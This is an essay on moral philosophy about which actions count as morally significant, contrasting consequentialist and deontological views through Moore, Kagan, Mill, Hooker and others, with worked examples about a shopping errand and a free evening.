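# Which actions are morally significant: consequentialist and deontological views of the scope of morality

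## What it means for an action to be morally significant

Moral philosophers disagree about how much of human conduct morality covers. Some hold that every action with consequences is open to moral judgement. Others hold that morality is a limited set of duties and prohibitions, such as the duty to keep promises and the prohibition on killing, and that most everyday actions fall outside it. Introductory accounts usually attribute the wide view to consequentialists and the narrow one to deontologists, the two main schools of thought about right action.

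Suppose a person drives to a shop, hesitates between beer and wine, buys the wine, and passes a charity's collection box on the way out without giving anything. Most people would say that morality bears on passing the box, and on the driving if the driver were drunk, but few would say it bears on the choice of wine. Yet the drive adds slightly to air pollution and to the danger on the road, the purchase sends money to one producer instead of another, and the money the shopper kept could have helped someone. Whether facts like these make an act morally significant depends partly on one's moral theory and partly on what one means by "morally significant".

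### The two families of theory

Consequentialists assess actions solely by the states of affairs they bring about, so they need an account of which states of affairs are good in themselves. Utilitarians choose welfare, which they understand as pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of desire; other consequentialists add further goods, such as a fair distribution of welfare. The best-known version, act-consequentialism, compares each act with its alternatives. Brad Hooker, in *Moral Theory & its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, defines its maximizing form as the view that an act is right if it produces at least as much total value as any alternative would, and wrong otherwise. So an act with good effects can still be wrong. In an example Thomas Hurka gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, spending an evening watching television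 is wrong if volunteering at a food bank would do more good, and volunteering there is also wrong if delivering medical aid abroad would do more still.

Deontologists hold that some acts are required or forbidden regardless of which outcome would be best. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore's *Deontological Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If nothing else is at stake, act-consequentialism requires the killing. Most deontologists forbid it as a violation of a constraint, a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Many also accept permissions not to do the most good. On the common view, a parent may save their own child even if the same effort would have saved two strangers' children.

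A moral theory can include constraints without permissions. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, recognised independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he also held, as Hurka notes, that one must produce as much good as one can when no such duty prevents it. Although Ross was not a consequentialist, his principle leaves the shopper at the collection box in much the same position as act-consequentialism does.

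### Three senses of "morally significant"

In its widest sense, "morally significant" applies to any act on which a moral verdict makes sense, even if the verdict is only "permissible". Buying wine qualifies, unlike the falling of a branch, if it is true (and not merely confused) to tell the shopper "you did nothing wrong". Some writers use the phrase this broadly. *Duties Beyond The Call Of Duty*, a symposium article on obligation and virtue, lists six categories of "morally significant actions", one of which is amoral or morally neutral actions.

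People more often mean that there is a moral reason for or against the act. Putting a coin in the box would help someone, which is a moral reason to do it. If beer and wine differ only in taste, no moral reason favours either, but if the vineyard cheats its pickers, there is a moral reason against choosing the wine. Such reasons may be weak, and philosophers call one that has real weight but can be outweighed a pro tanto reason. Pro tanto reasons can also balance exactly, in which case moral reasons bear on the choice even though morality overall favours neither option.

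The phrase can also mean that the act is required or forbidden. Driving drunk and walking out without paying are both morally significant in this sense. Stephen Darwall (2017) argues that reasons, however weighty, do not by themselves amount to a requirement. On his account, obligation has a built-in connection with accountability and culpability, so someone who fails in an obligation without excuse is answerable for it. Being recommended by moral reasons has no such connection, so one could grant that there are excellent moral reasons to give to the charity and still deny that the shopper who walks past has anything to answer for.

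Consequentialists and deontologists often misunderstand each other because they use "morally significant" in different senses. Suppose a consequentialist calls a shopper's choice of wine over beer morally significant because it affects a vineyard, a brewery and the shopper's health, and a deontologist replies that nobody has a duty to buy beer. The reply doesn't refute the claim, since there can be moral reasons for or against an act that no duty governs. Consequentialists can make a similar mistake. A deontologist who says that most of a shopping trip falls outside morality may mean only that no duty settles those choices. A consequentialist may take this to mean that no moral verdict could apply to them, and object that the wine might be stolen, but the deontologist never denied that stealing it would be wrong.

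Act-consequentialists can slip from one sense to another particularly easily, because within their theory the slip is nearly harmless. Suppose the only moral reasons are differences in the value of outcomes, and buying the beer would lead to a slightly better outcome than buying the wine. Then buying the wine is wrong by the definition above, because it produces less value than an available alternative, however small the difference. In a theory with permissions this doesn't follow, because the shopper may be free to do the less good thing. So an act-consequentialist's step from "there is something to be said for the beer" to "you must buy the beer" is valid given the theory, but it is not an argument against permissions.

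Consequentialists and deontologists may mean different things by "wrong." According to Hooker, most act-consequentialists think guilt and resentment are appropriate only when having those attitudes would do the most good, whether or not the act was wrong. So an act-consequentialist can say it is wrong to walk past the collection box without meaning that anybody should blame the shopper. Darwall, who ties wrongness to culpability, would find it strange to call an act wrong if nobody should be blamed for it. The two sides still disagree about whether the shopper was morally free to keep the money, but the disagreement is smaller than their shared use of "wrong" suggests.

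### The verdicts an act can receive

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, traditionally defines its categories in terms of a single notion, such as "required". An act is forbidden if omitting it is required, permissible if it is not forbidden, and optional if neither doing it nor omitting it is required. Every act is then exactly one of required, optional or forbidden, assuming that nothing is both required and forbidden. Someone who has promised one friend that they will meet Jones this afternoon, and another friend that they won't, might well doubt that assumption.

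Philosophers long called actions that are neither required nor forbidden "indifferent". J. O. Urmson challenged this in 1958 with examples such as a soldier who falls on a live grenade to save comrades. Duty does not require this sacrifice, but it is clearly not morally indifferent. According to Horgan and Timmons (2010), Urmson wanted to expand the prevailing scheme by adding a category for the supererogatory, meaning acts that are morally good to do but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives a more ordinary example, a faculty meeting that one is free to skip, though it matters whether one goes.

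Paul McNamara's *Supererogation, Inside and Out* describes a case in which optional actions are not morally indifferent. You are obliged to give someone delicate and troubling news. The least you may do is send a carefully worded email; telephoning is better, and going in person is best. The case assumes that it would be wrong to do more than one of these. Each is optional, since you may choose another, but none is indifferent, because your choice affects how well you treat the other person. Whether you wear black trousers that day, by contrast, is indifferent.

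The general test sorts all your permissible courses of action into levels by how much morally relevant good they do. A feature of your conduct is indifferent if, at every level, you could either have it or lack it. You can wear black trousers while emailing, telephoning or visiting, so wearing them is indifferent. Telephoning is optional but not indifferent, because you must telephone to reach the middle level and must not telephone to reach either of the others. McNamara calls whatever is not indifferent "significant". This is close to saying that a moral reason bears on it, except that an act with exactly balanced moral reasons for and against it would be indifferent on this test.

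The test covers omissions as well as acts because an act can be morally neutral to perform and still not be indifferent, if failing to perform it would be good or bad. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa drew this distinction in 1966, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) quotes. Paying for the wine is a plausible case, since it earns the shopper no moral credit but leaving without paying would be theft.

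The table gives the verdicts, with examples that follow everyday opinion. The "optional" category includes both indifferent and supererogatory acts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Omitting it would be wrong | Paying for the bottle |
| Forbidden | Doing it would be wrong | Driving to the shop drunk |
| Optional | Neither required nor forbidden | Putting a coin in the box, or walking past it |
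| Indifferent | Permissible, and morality favours neither doing nor omitting it | Taking wine instead of beer when only taste is at stake |
| Supererogatory | Morally good to do but not required | Giving the charity all the money meant for the wine |

On the everyday view, walking past the box is optional but worse than giving. English marks the difference between what is better and what is required with "ought" and "must". "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to go" makes sense, and would be a contradiction if "ought" meant "must". Someone who tells the shopper "you ought to have given something" may mean only that giving would have been better, while the shopper hears that it was required.

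An act-consequentialist would need a different table. For them, an act is optional only if it ties for best with an alternative that leaves it out. Neither of two acts tied for best is morally better than the other, so the optional acts are the same as the indifferent ones. The row for supererogation is empty, because the best act is required unless another is equally good.

### Scope, stringency, authority and intrusiveness

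Much of the resistance to the claim that every act is morally significant comes from fear of what living under such a morality would be like. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Human Morality* (1992) that this fear conflates separate questions. In a review of the book, Joseph Raz sets out four of these questions, each of which allows a different reply to the complaint that morality is too demanding.

The scope of morality is the range of acts that are subject to moral assessment. Morality is pervasive if that range includes every voluntary act, even choosing a bottle of wine. Scheffler believes that it is pervasive, which Raz paraphrases as the view that "no voluntary human action is in principle resistant to moral assessment". The disagreement about scope is partly about definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, some people take it to be true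 by definition that morality governs only dealings between persons, while others regard this as a substantive claim that needs defending. If a shopper lives alone and the wine will harm nobody else, those who accept the definition will place drinking it outside morality before considering any argument about consequences or duties.

Stringency is how much morality requires people to give up, and it varies independently of scope. Scheffler holds that morality is both pervasive and moderate. According to the abstract of his chapter on the question, it still allows people in favourable circumstances to do as they please within broad limits. On this view every part of the errand gets a verdict, and the verdict is nearly always "permissible". One could also hold the reverse, that morality covers few acts but demands a great deal where it does apply. Even if morality contained very few duties, a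 strict prohibition on killing would require someone whose only hope of survival is to kill an innocent person to accept death.

A short list of duties need not be demanding in practice. An extreme example is a libertarian view on which people have duties not to harm or interfere with others but no duty to help them. Hurka calls it completely undemanding, since it would not require the shopper to help anyone, even when helping would involve no sacrifice.

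Authority concerns whether moral reasons always outweigh other reasons. Even if the shopper was wrong to pass the box, we can still ask whether the shopper had most reason, all things considered, to stop and give, or whether it can sometimes be rational to act against morality. Scheffler leaves this open. Authority is easy to confuse with scope, because "morality doesn't decide what I drink" can mean either that no moral verdict applies to the drink or that one applies but other considerations outweigh it.

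A morality would be intrusive if it required people to check whether each act is morally permissible before doing it, even taking a sip of coffee, which is Raz's example. Morality can be pervasive in scope without being intrusive. Scheffler argues that a person can respond to morality without thinking about it if they meet two conditions. They would not have acted as they did if they had believed it wrong, and if they had noticed some sign that it was wrong, they would have held back unless further thought gave them reason to discount it. A shopper who reaches for a bottle of wine thinking only of dinner meets that standard if they would have stopped on learning that the bottle was stolen.

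Raz agrees, but thinks the difficulty goes further than Scheffler allows, because it applies to duties as well as permissible acts. Suppose parents have a duty to develop their children's appreciation of music, and some do so purely because they love music, without ever thinking of duty. It would be odd to fault them. If they are not at fault, then people can do what morality requires without thinking about morality, and how much someone thinks about morality in a day is a poor guide to how much of the day morality covers.

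### The simple picture

In the usual account of the dispute, consequentialists hold that every act has some outcome that is better or worse than its alternatives, so every act is required or forbidden. Alexander and Moore report the familiar complaint that this theory leaves "no realm of moral indifference". Deontologists, in the same account, hold that morality consists of particular duties and prohibitions, and that people who keep to these may otherwise live as they like. In the errand example, the consequentialist judges the drive, the bottle and the box, while the deontologist checks only that the shopper endangered nobody and paid.

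This picture does not fully fit what members of each school actually hold. Even the strictest act-consequentialist must treat a few acts as indifferent, because their outcomes are exactly tied, and some consequentialists require only an outcome that is good enough. Ross, a deontologist, left people very little freedom once they had followed his list of duties. The picture also confuses scope with stringency, since a theory could assign a moral status to every act and find nearly all of them permissible. Its most basic assumption is the consequentialist one that having effects is enough to make the choice between beer and wine a moral matter.

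## The case that every action with consequences is morally significant

Whatever people do, they leave the world slightly different from how it would otherwise have been. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling (1998), who are deontologists, begin *On Defending Deontology* with this observation because they think it explains the appeal of consequentialism, which they reject. If the only thing that matters morally is how well things go, and every act makes some difference to how things go, then every act with consequences is open to moral judgement. Buying wine and driving an ambulance differ in how much is at stake, but on this view the same standard applies to both.

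### Three ways to spend an evening

Act-consequentialism turns this thought into a procedure of listing the acts open to a person, working out how good each act's outcome would be, and requiring the act with the best outcome.

Suppose someone has a free evening and could volunteer at a food bank, see a film or idle at home. The table gives invented figures for how much each option benefits that person and everyone else. On the simplest version of the theory, a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it, so the value of each outcome is the sum of the two figures.

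| Option | Benefit to self | Benefit to others | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | 1 | 8 | 9 | Required |
| Seeing a film | 6 | 0 | 6 | Forbidden |
| Idling | 2 | 0 | 2 | Forbidden |

Only volunteering is permitted. Going to the cinema is better than idling, but it is still wrong, even though it harms nobody and breaks no promise. Staying at home is also wrong, because idling is an option with an outcome like the others.

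The theory does not always favour self-sacrifice. As Shelly Kagan notes in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), the agent's own well-being counts too. If the food bank already had plenty of helpers, so that volunteering brought others only 4 units, its total would fall to 5, less than the film's. The person would then be required to watch the film, and volunteering would be wrong.

An act is indifferent on this theory only when it ties for best. If the food bank offers an early and a late shift and each would total 9, the volunteer may take either. Two equally enjoyable films would each total 6, so both are forbidden because 9 is available, even though most people would consider the choice between them neutral. How often ties for best occur depends on how precisely outcomes can be compared. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, allows that some options may be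 good in such different ways that no scale ranks them, which would leave a little more room for free choice than exact ties alone.

Nobody knows exactly what an act will lead to, so consequentialists often work with expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. McNaughton and Rawling describe a choice between an act with an even chance of producing 0 or 10 units and another that is sure to produce 9. The gamble might turn out best, but its expected value is 5, so a sensible consequentialist requires the safe act. The figures in the table can also be read as estimates made before the evening begins.

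### Moore's definition of duty

The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that "I am morally bound to perform this action" means the same as "this action will produce the greatest possible amount of good in the universe". He thought no other account of duty was possible.

Moore reached this view by elimination. He thought that to call an action someone's absolute duty is to say that performing it has a unique value. This can't mean that the action is the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, since people have many duties and neither could be true of all of them. The remaining possibility is that the world as a whole will be better if the person performs this action than if they do anything else they could have done. On his account, an act is permissible if no alternative would cause more good,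 so more than one act can be permissible when several tie for best.

This definition greatly extends the reach of morality in two ways. First, Moore abolishes the usual distinction between duty and what is merely expedient. People ordinarily think that taking the quicker train or repairing a roof before winter is sensible without being a duty. On Moore's account, it is a duty if it is the most useful thing to do, and wrong if it isn't. Second, a person's options include acts that never crossed their mind, provided they could have done them if they had thought of them. Someone who spends the evening at the food bank when visiting a lonely neighbour would have done more good has failed to do their duty, even if they never thought of the neighbour. Moore adds that we don't blame people very severely for such omissions.

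Moore also accepted the awkward result that we never have any reason to suppose that a particular action is our duty. An act's effects may continue without end, and nobody can trace them all or compare them with the effects of every alternative. He therefore limited practical ethics to finding the best of the few alternatives people are likely to consider, and thought even that immensely difficult.

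The argument by elimination works only if calling an act a duty is a claim about its value. W. D. Ross rejected this in a lecture on *The Nature of Rightness and Obligation*, arguing that ordinary people who say it is right to keep promises are not necessarily thinking about the total consequences of doing so. Moore also treats "it would have been better not to do this" as obviously equivalent to "this ought not to have been done". Schroeder (2010), in *You Don't Have to Do What's Best!*, denies this. Even if giving more to famine relief would be very good, he argues, it doesn't follow that anyone is required to do it. Moore's definition rules this position out, so it can't be used to show that the position is mistaken. A consequentialist does better to drop the claim about what "duty" means and argue that people in fact have reason to produce good outcomes.

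### Kagan's standing reason to promote the good

Kagan's argument takes this form and starts from beliefs his opponents share. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989) he writes that morality's demands "pervade every aspect and moment of our lives", and admits that few people believe it. Most people are what he calls moderates, who think that morality requires some sacrifices for others, but that beyond a certain point people may decline to make them.

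Björn Eriksson (1991), in a Swedish review of Kagan's book, sets out the central step of the argument. Moderates agree that you must pull a drowning child out of the water if the rescue requires little sacrifice, but they say that you are no longer required to try once the sacrifice is large enough. Kagan asks what has happened to the reason you had when the rescue was easy. The child's life is worth as much as it was before, so it would be strange if the reason could, in his phrase, "pop in and out of existence" as the sacrifice changed. It is more plausible that the same reason is there throughout and that something prevents it from being decisive when the sacrifice is large. Kagan thinks the reason is that the rescue would do good. He calls it a pro tanto reason, and in his usage such a reason is always in force.

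If there is always a moral reason to do good, there is one on a free evening when nobody is drowning. Volunteering would do some good that seeing a film wouldn't, so there is a moral reason to volunteer, whether or not anyone is required to. This supports the wide view of morality's scope without relying on act-consequentialism. Moderates can accept this much and still hold that seeing the film is permissible, but they can no longer say that how one spends a free evening has nothing to do with morality.

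Kagan goes further and argues that volunteering is required. If a standing reason favours it, moderates must explain why that reason doesn't settle the matter. The obvious answer is that the person would lose 5 units of enjoyment by volunteering. Kagan replies that this appeal to cost, if it works, would also justify doing harm. In Eriksson's version of the example, a moderate thinks you may let a stranger die if saving them would cost you a million kronor. But refraining from murdering a stranger for their million would leave you worse off by the same amount, and no moderate thinks that this makes the murder permissible. So moderates need a further principle to explain why costs don't justify harm, and Kagan argues that the attempts to supply one fail.

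Kagan raises another difficulty in his 1984 essay. Moderates want people to be free either to make a sacrifice or to refuse it, but it is hard to find an account of reasons that permits both. David Heyd, who wrote a book on supererogation, held that reasons to pursue one's own ends and reasons to promote human welfare cannot be compared in strength. That would explain why either choice is allowed, but it would also allow someone to refuse a rescue that required no sacrifice. Thomas Nagel thought that the two kinds of reason can be compared and that personal reasons are sometimes stronger. This explains why people may then pursue their own ends, but not why they may make the sacrifice instead, since they would be acting against the stronger reasons. Kagan concludes that ordinary morality is "precariously perched between two extremes" because many arguments against consequentialism also undermine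 the requirements that moderates want to keep.

Eriksson accepts much of this, but not all. One defense of the moderate is that a reason can make an act obligatory only if it can move the person to act. Kagan answers that people would be moved to make large sacrifices if they pictured other people's suffering vividly enough. Eriksson points out that vividly picturing their own losses would presumably pull them the other way. Kagan's strategy also depends on the assumption that any departure from promoting the good needs a special justification, which Thomas Hurka, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls perhaps controversial.

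These doubts are about whether volunteering is required, but the scope of morality depends more on whether the drowning child shows that there is a reason as general as Kagan thinks. The duty to save the child might instead rest on a reason to rescue people from serious danger, which would not apply on most evenings. Hurka reports that some philosophers treat emergency rescue as a separate and stronger duty than general beneficence. But if pushing a button would give a stranger some small pleasure without burdening anyone, it is hard to believe that there is no reason at all to push it. So Kagan seems to be right that small benefits to others count for something, although they provide only weak reasons.

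It is less clear whether benefits to oneself also provide moral reasons. Seeing the film and idling differ only in how much the person enjoys the evening, 6 units against 2. A strictly impartial theory counts that difference like any other. But many people would say that someone who sits at home bored when they could have enjoyed a film has been foolish but not immoral. If moral reasons come only from other people's good, as some philosophers hold, no moral reason favours the film over idling. Kagan's argument from the drowning child doesn't settle this, because the reason in that case is to help someone else.

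### Motives, rules and institutions

If we judge acts by their outcomes, it is hard to see why we shouldn't judge other things that way too. The classical utilitarians did so with motives. Jeremy Bentham held that motives are good or bad only because of their effects, and Henry Sidgwick argued that if people make the world happier by acting from motives other than universal benevolence, those motives are preferable on utilitarian grounds. *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything* (Ord 2008) collects these passages as forerunners of global consequentialism, the view that everything should be assessed by its consequences.

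Ord takes the name from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's *Global Consequentialism* (2000). They hold that the right thing of any kind is the best thing of that kind. The right act is the one with more value than any other the person could have performed, and the right set of motives is the one it would be most valuable to have, out of those the person might have had. In *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000), Kagan reaches a similar position by arguing against theories that assess one kind of thing directly and everything else through it. Rule-consequentialism, for example, assesses rules by their results and acts by whether they comply with the best rules. Kagan calls whatever a theory assesses an evaluative focal point. He thinks a plausible consequentialism would directly assess acts, rules, motives and institutions, as well as atoms, sewer systems and suns.

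On this view, volunteering on the free evening may be the right act, but whether the person has the right habits and attachments is a separate moral question, as is whether the town has the best system for feeding people who cannot afford food. The answers need not match. Suppose a parent stays at home with a child out of affection when the food bank is badly short of help. Love may be the best motive for the parent to have, and staying at home may still be the wrong act. Ord notes that Robert Adams, who proposed judging motives by their results, thought this inconsistent with act-consequentialism. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends the global view against a charge of inconsistency.

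Assessing suns does not by itself widen the scope of morality. Calling one climate better than another is a claim about value, and no one acts rightly or wrongly by living in a worse one. Ord notes that Derek Parfit, who applied consequentialism even to the colour of people's eyes, spoke of the "best" climate and the "best" motives but kept "ought" for what people do. Pettit and Smith, by contrast, speak of the right motives and the right rules as well as the right acts. Greaves includes only the types of thing that are suitable for such verdicts. McElwee (2020) is more sceptical. In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, he argues that consequentialist claims about things other than acts are most plausible as claims about reasons for action. He thinks consequentialism gives an implausible account of other ethical concepts, which concern what people have reason to feel.

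McElwee's argument reduces global consequentialism to a claim about a larger set of acts, such as cultivating a motive, teaching a rule or reforming an institution. This still extends the scope of morality considerably, because people can change their own habits and affections, if only slowly, and so can be right or wrong to leave them as they are.

### The complaint about moral indifference

Critics find the theory suffocating because it leaves no actions morally indifferent, and Hurka adds that it allows "no moral time off". The complaint is accurate in the evening example, and the theory looks harsher as the number of options grows. If there are a hundred ways to spend the evening and one is best, the other ninety-nine are wrong.

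F. H. Bradley complained in 1876 that utilitarianism would condemn people to "an incessant practical casuistry", a phrase Pettit quotes. He thought that making every decision by reference to the general good would be the death of morality. A person living that way would have to assess everything they did, even eating breakfast or phoning a friend.

A reader who wrote to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, had a different worry. The reader found it odd to call buying a morning cup of coffee even "morally permissible", as if one needed permission. This complaint would remain if nobody ever stopped to think about the coffee, because the reader is bothered that a moral verdict applies to the purchase at all.

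### Judging acts and deciding what to do

Consequentialists answer Bradley with an old distinction between the criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and the method a person should use to decide what to do. Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end people consciously aim at. John Austin, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, said that no sound utilitarian had ever supposed that a lover should kiss "with an eye to a common weal". Later consequentialists, including Eugene Bales and Peter Railton, have defended the same distinction.

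There is a consequentialist reason not to calculate the best act on every occasion, since people who try to do so waste time, make mistakes, and may wear themselves out. Imagine someone who asks every evening for a month which option would do the most good. They volunteer for eight evenings, collapse from exhaustion, and idle through the remaining twenty-two. Using the figures in the table, their month produces 8 × 9 + 22 × 2 = 116 units. A second person volunteers two evenings a week, eight in all, and goes to the cinema on the others without deliberating. Their month produces 8 × 9 + 22 × 6 = 204 units. So by consequentialist standards the second person's way of living is better, though it involves far less moral reflection.

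This is a good answer to Bradley, because a theory that tells people to judge acts by their results doesn't tell them to calculate all the time. But it doesn't change what the theory implies about each evening. On any one of the twenty-two cinema evenings, the second person could have taken an extra shift, which would have produced 9 units instead of 6, provided that one more shift wouldn't have exhausted them. So going to the cinema was wrong on each of those evenings. Hurka argues that all such replies concern how it is best to think, and leave every act that falls short of the maximum objectively wrong. Consequentialists can add that the film-goer isn't to blame, since they were following the best method available to them, but excusing someone in this way assumes that they did something wrong.

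The reply widens the scope of morality. Ord's thesis, *Beyond Action*, argues that under consequentialism people should adopt whichever motives and ways of deciding lead to the best results, so a person's way of making decisions is also right or wrong. Thinking too much about small choices is then a moral mistake, as is thinking too little about large ones.

The AskPhilosophers reader noticed that a utilitarian may decide not to subject coffee to moral reasoning, but can reach that conclusion only by applying utilitarian reasoning to the question of what to reason about. This doesn't mean that utilitarians must constantly evaluate their choices. A habit can be the best one to have even if nobody has worked out that it is, and someone who wants to check can do so once in a while. But the reader is right that utilitarianism applies even to buying coffee. The purchase is still morally right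 or wrong, even though the utilitarian leaves it unexamined because examining it isn't worth the trouble.

Samuel Scheffler's shopper, described earlier in the account of unreflective morality, picks up a bottle without thinking about morality, but would not have done so had they believed it wrong. That condition is easy to satisfy if nearly everything one does in a shop is permissible. It is harder for a convinced act-consequentialist at the cinema, who knows, or could quickly work out, that a shift at the food bank would do more good. To relax and enjoy the film, they have to accept that they are acting wrongly, and will do so thousands of times over a lifetime, because trying to avoid it would make things worse.

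Pettit offers a way to soften the verdict by distinguishing a weak sense of "ought", in which a person ought to do whatever is best, from a strong sense, in which the act is also obligatory. The best act is not obligatory, he suggests, if it would impose a burden so heavy that we would be unwilling to blame someone for refusing it. If most people wouldn't blame someone for seeing a film instead of giving up 5 units of enjoyment to volunteer, then that person ought to volunteer only in the weak sense. This would make the theory less stringent, since seeing the film would no longer be forbidden, but it would not reduce the theory's scope. The choice would still matter morally because volunteering would still be better. To say that seeing the film is just as right as volunteering, a consequentialist has to change the criterion of rightness, for example by requiring only that an outcome be good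 enough.

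## Consequentialists who leave some actions optional or outside morality

A consequentialist can judge acts by their outcomes without holding that people must always bring about the best outcome. Act-consequentialists accept this further claim about duty, but several other consequentialists reject it. The earliest of these was John Stuart Mill, the leading British utilitarian of the nineteenth century.

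### Mill on duty and punishment

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill writes that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", which sounds like a scale for grading every act. This fits awkwardly with the fifth chapter, where he argues that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, other people's opinion or their own conscience. A duty is something that others may exact "from a person, as one exacts a debt". Other things are not duties, even though we want people to do them, admire those who do and perhaps even despise those who don't, because we don't think that failing to do them deserves punishment. Darwall's account is similar in that it ties obligation to being answerable for failure.

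On the free evening, volunteering at the food bank would produce 9 units of benefit (8 of them for others), seeing a film 6 and idling 2, so act-consequentialism forbids the film. On Mill's view, seeing the film is wrong only if the film-goer deserves at least a bad conscience, and it is hard to believe that they do. They would deserve one if they had promised the food bank to come.

In *A System of Logic*, Mill sets out the larger scheme behind this. He divides the Art of Life into three departments: morality, which deals with the right in human conduct; prudence or policy, which deals with the expedient; and aesthetics, which deals with the beautiful or noble. The principle of promoting happiness governs all three. So Mill can call it expedient to take the quicker train and noble to make a great sacrifice, and defend both judgements by appeal to happiness, without calling either act a duty.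 G. E. Moore defines duty so that the most useful act is always obligatory, which removes the divisions between these departments.

Mill argued in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865) that duty has limits. Comte, the founder of positivism, had designed a secular religion whose followers were to live for others and suppress their personal desires. He condemned as immoral even the enjoyment of food beyond what health and strength require. Mill called him "a morality-intoxicated man" and compared him to the extreme Calvinists, for whom whatever is not a duty is a sin. Mill replied that there is a region of "positive worthiness" between duty and sin. He held that everyone must meet a certain standard of altruism, and that whatever they do beyond it earns gratitude and moral praise without being obligatory. Mill therefore treats these further acts as optional but still within morality.

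Mill gives utilitarian reasons for not making it a duty always to do what is best. He thought people are probably happier when each pursues their own happiness, within rules that protect everyone else, than when everyone aims only at the good of others. So he held that blame and punishment should enforce what gives other people a fair chance, mainly not harming them and keeping one's commitments. He adds customary kindnesses, because anyone who enjoys the advantages of a society leads others to expect them. As an uncommon virtue becomes common, it becomes an obligation, so the range of duties keeps growing. For example, volunteers at a food bank deserve thanks when few people help, but if almost everyone in town took a weekly turn, someone who never went might deserve reproach.

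Scholars disagree about how these passages fit together. In the introduction to *The Blackwell Guide to Mill's Utilitarianism*, West (2006) reports that one contributor, Alan Fuchs, reads Mill as judging acts by useful rules, while another, L. W. Sumner, reads him as an act-utilitarian who recommends rules only as a way of deciding what to do. Jacobson (2008) thinks the usual portrait of Mill as a maximizing act-consequentialist is a profound misreading, because it neglects his view that morality is only one sphere of the Art of Life. Zimmerman traces the punishment test to Alexander Bain, whose work on moral judgement Mill cites. On Bain's account, people usually call conduct "immoral" only when it is substandard, not whenever it falls short of the ideal.

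### Judging blame by its outcomes

Under Mill's test, an act is wrong if the person who did it ought to suffer for it, and a utilitarian has to explain this "ought". Reproaching someone is itself an act with consequences, and act-consequentialists usually separate the question of when to reproach someone from the question of whether that person acted wrongly. Mill joins the two, which suggests that an act is wrong exactly when blaming the person for it would have the best results.

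Suppose a friend's mild reproach would lead the film-goer to volunteer at the food bank on the next such evening, which would produce 3 units more than seeing a film. If the reproach would do less than 3 units of harm in hurt feelings, the friend ought to deliver it, so seeing the film was wrong. If it would do 4 units of harm, or the film-goer would ignore it, seeing the film was not wrong. If blame did no harm and always worked, it would be best to blame everything short of the best action, and Mill's test would give the same verdicts as act-consequentialism. Blame does hurt and often fails, so the verdicts sometimes differ. But how much freedom the test leaves people depends on how well blame works, which seems the wrong basis for it.

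A further difficulty is that it may be useful to blame an innocent person as an example to others, but nobody would conclude that this person had done wrong. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, therefore separates acts of blame, which a consequentialist assesses like any other act, from the judgement that someone is blameworthy. Mill could say that an act is wrong if it merits this judgement, whether or not anyone should voice it. That gives more familiar verdicts, but he would then need an account of merit that doesn't depend on the effects of blaming.

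A utilitarian does better to assess whole practices of blame. Mill himself says that the reason to abstain from certain acts, even when they would do good in the particular case, is that they are "of a class which, if practiced generally, would be generally injurious". A society in which people feel guilty about breaking promises is worth having, however tactful or thick-skinned particular people are. A society that made people feel guilty about every evening at the cinema would probably be miserable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Mill uses the name "sanction utilitarianism" for the reading on which wrong acts are those liable to blame. If the sanctions are general practices, this view is close to rule-consequentialism.

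### The best code of rules

Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) develops the best-known modern version of rule-consequentialism. On this theory, an act is wrong only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it. To internalize a rule is to be disposed to follow it, to feel guilty about breaking it and to resent others who break it. Expected value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, minus the burdens of getting people to accept the code. The outcome of a particular act matters only where a rule mentions it, as in Hooker's rule requiring people to prevent disasters.

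Most of the evening's options would then be morally optional. Hooker thinks that the best code would require people to help those in need until their total sacrifice over a lifetime became significant. Someone who was doing that could see the film even though volunteering would do more good. They could also idle, because teaching every generation to feel guilty about dull evenings would hardly be worthwhile. But Mulgan expects the required sacrifice to be heavy in the actual world, and possibly heavier when other people fail to do their share.

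The standard objection, which David Lyons made famous in the 1960s, is that this theory collapses into act-consequentialism. Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it 1,001. A code with the rule "keep your promises, except in cases like this one" would then produce 1 unit more than a code with the rule "keep your promises". The same argument applies to every other case in which breaking a rule would produce more good. Once the code includes all these exceptions, it permits exactly the acts that have the best outcomes, as act-consequentialism does.

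Hooker replies that the objection compares codes as if people followed them perfectly and without effort, whereas his theory compares codes that people have to learn and live by. A rule with thousands of exceptions would be very hard to teach, and people would misapply it, often in their own favour. It would also destroy trust, because nobody could rely on a promise if the person who made it was ready to break it for one extra unit of good. William Shaw, a contributor to West's guide, defends the place of rules within ordinary utilitarianism by describing a traffic system whose only law is "drive so as to maximize welfare". Even very clever drivers would do badly under it, because the best thing for each to do depends on what the others will do, and they need settled rules to predict that. So the best code to internalize has fairly simple rules, which will sometimes forbid the act with the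 best outcome.

This seems to me a point on which Hooker wins.

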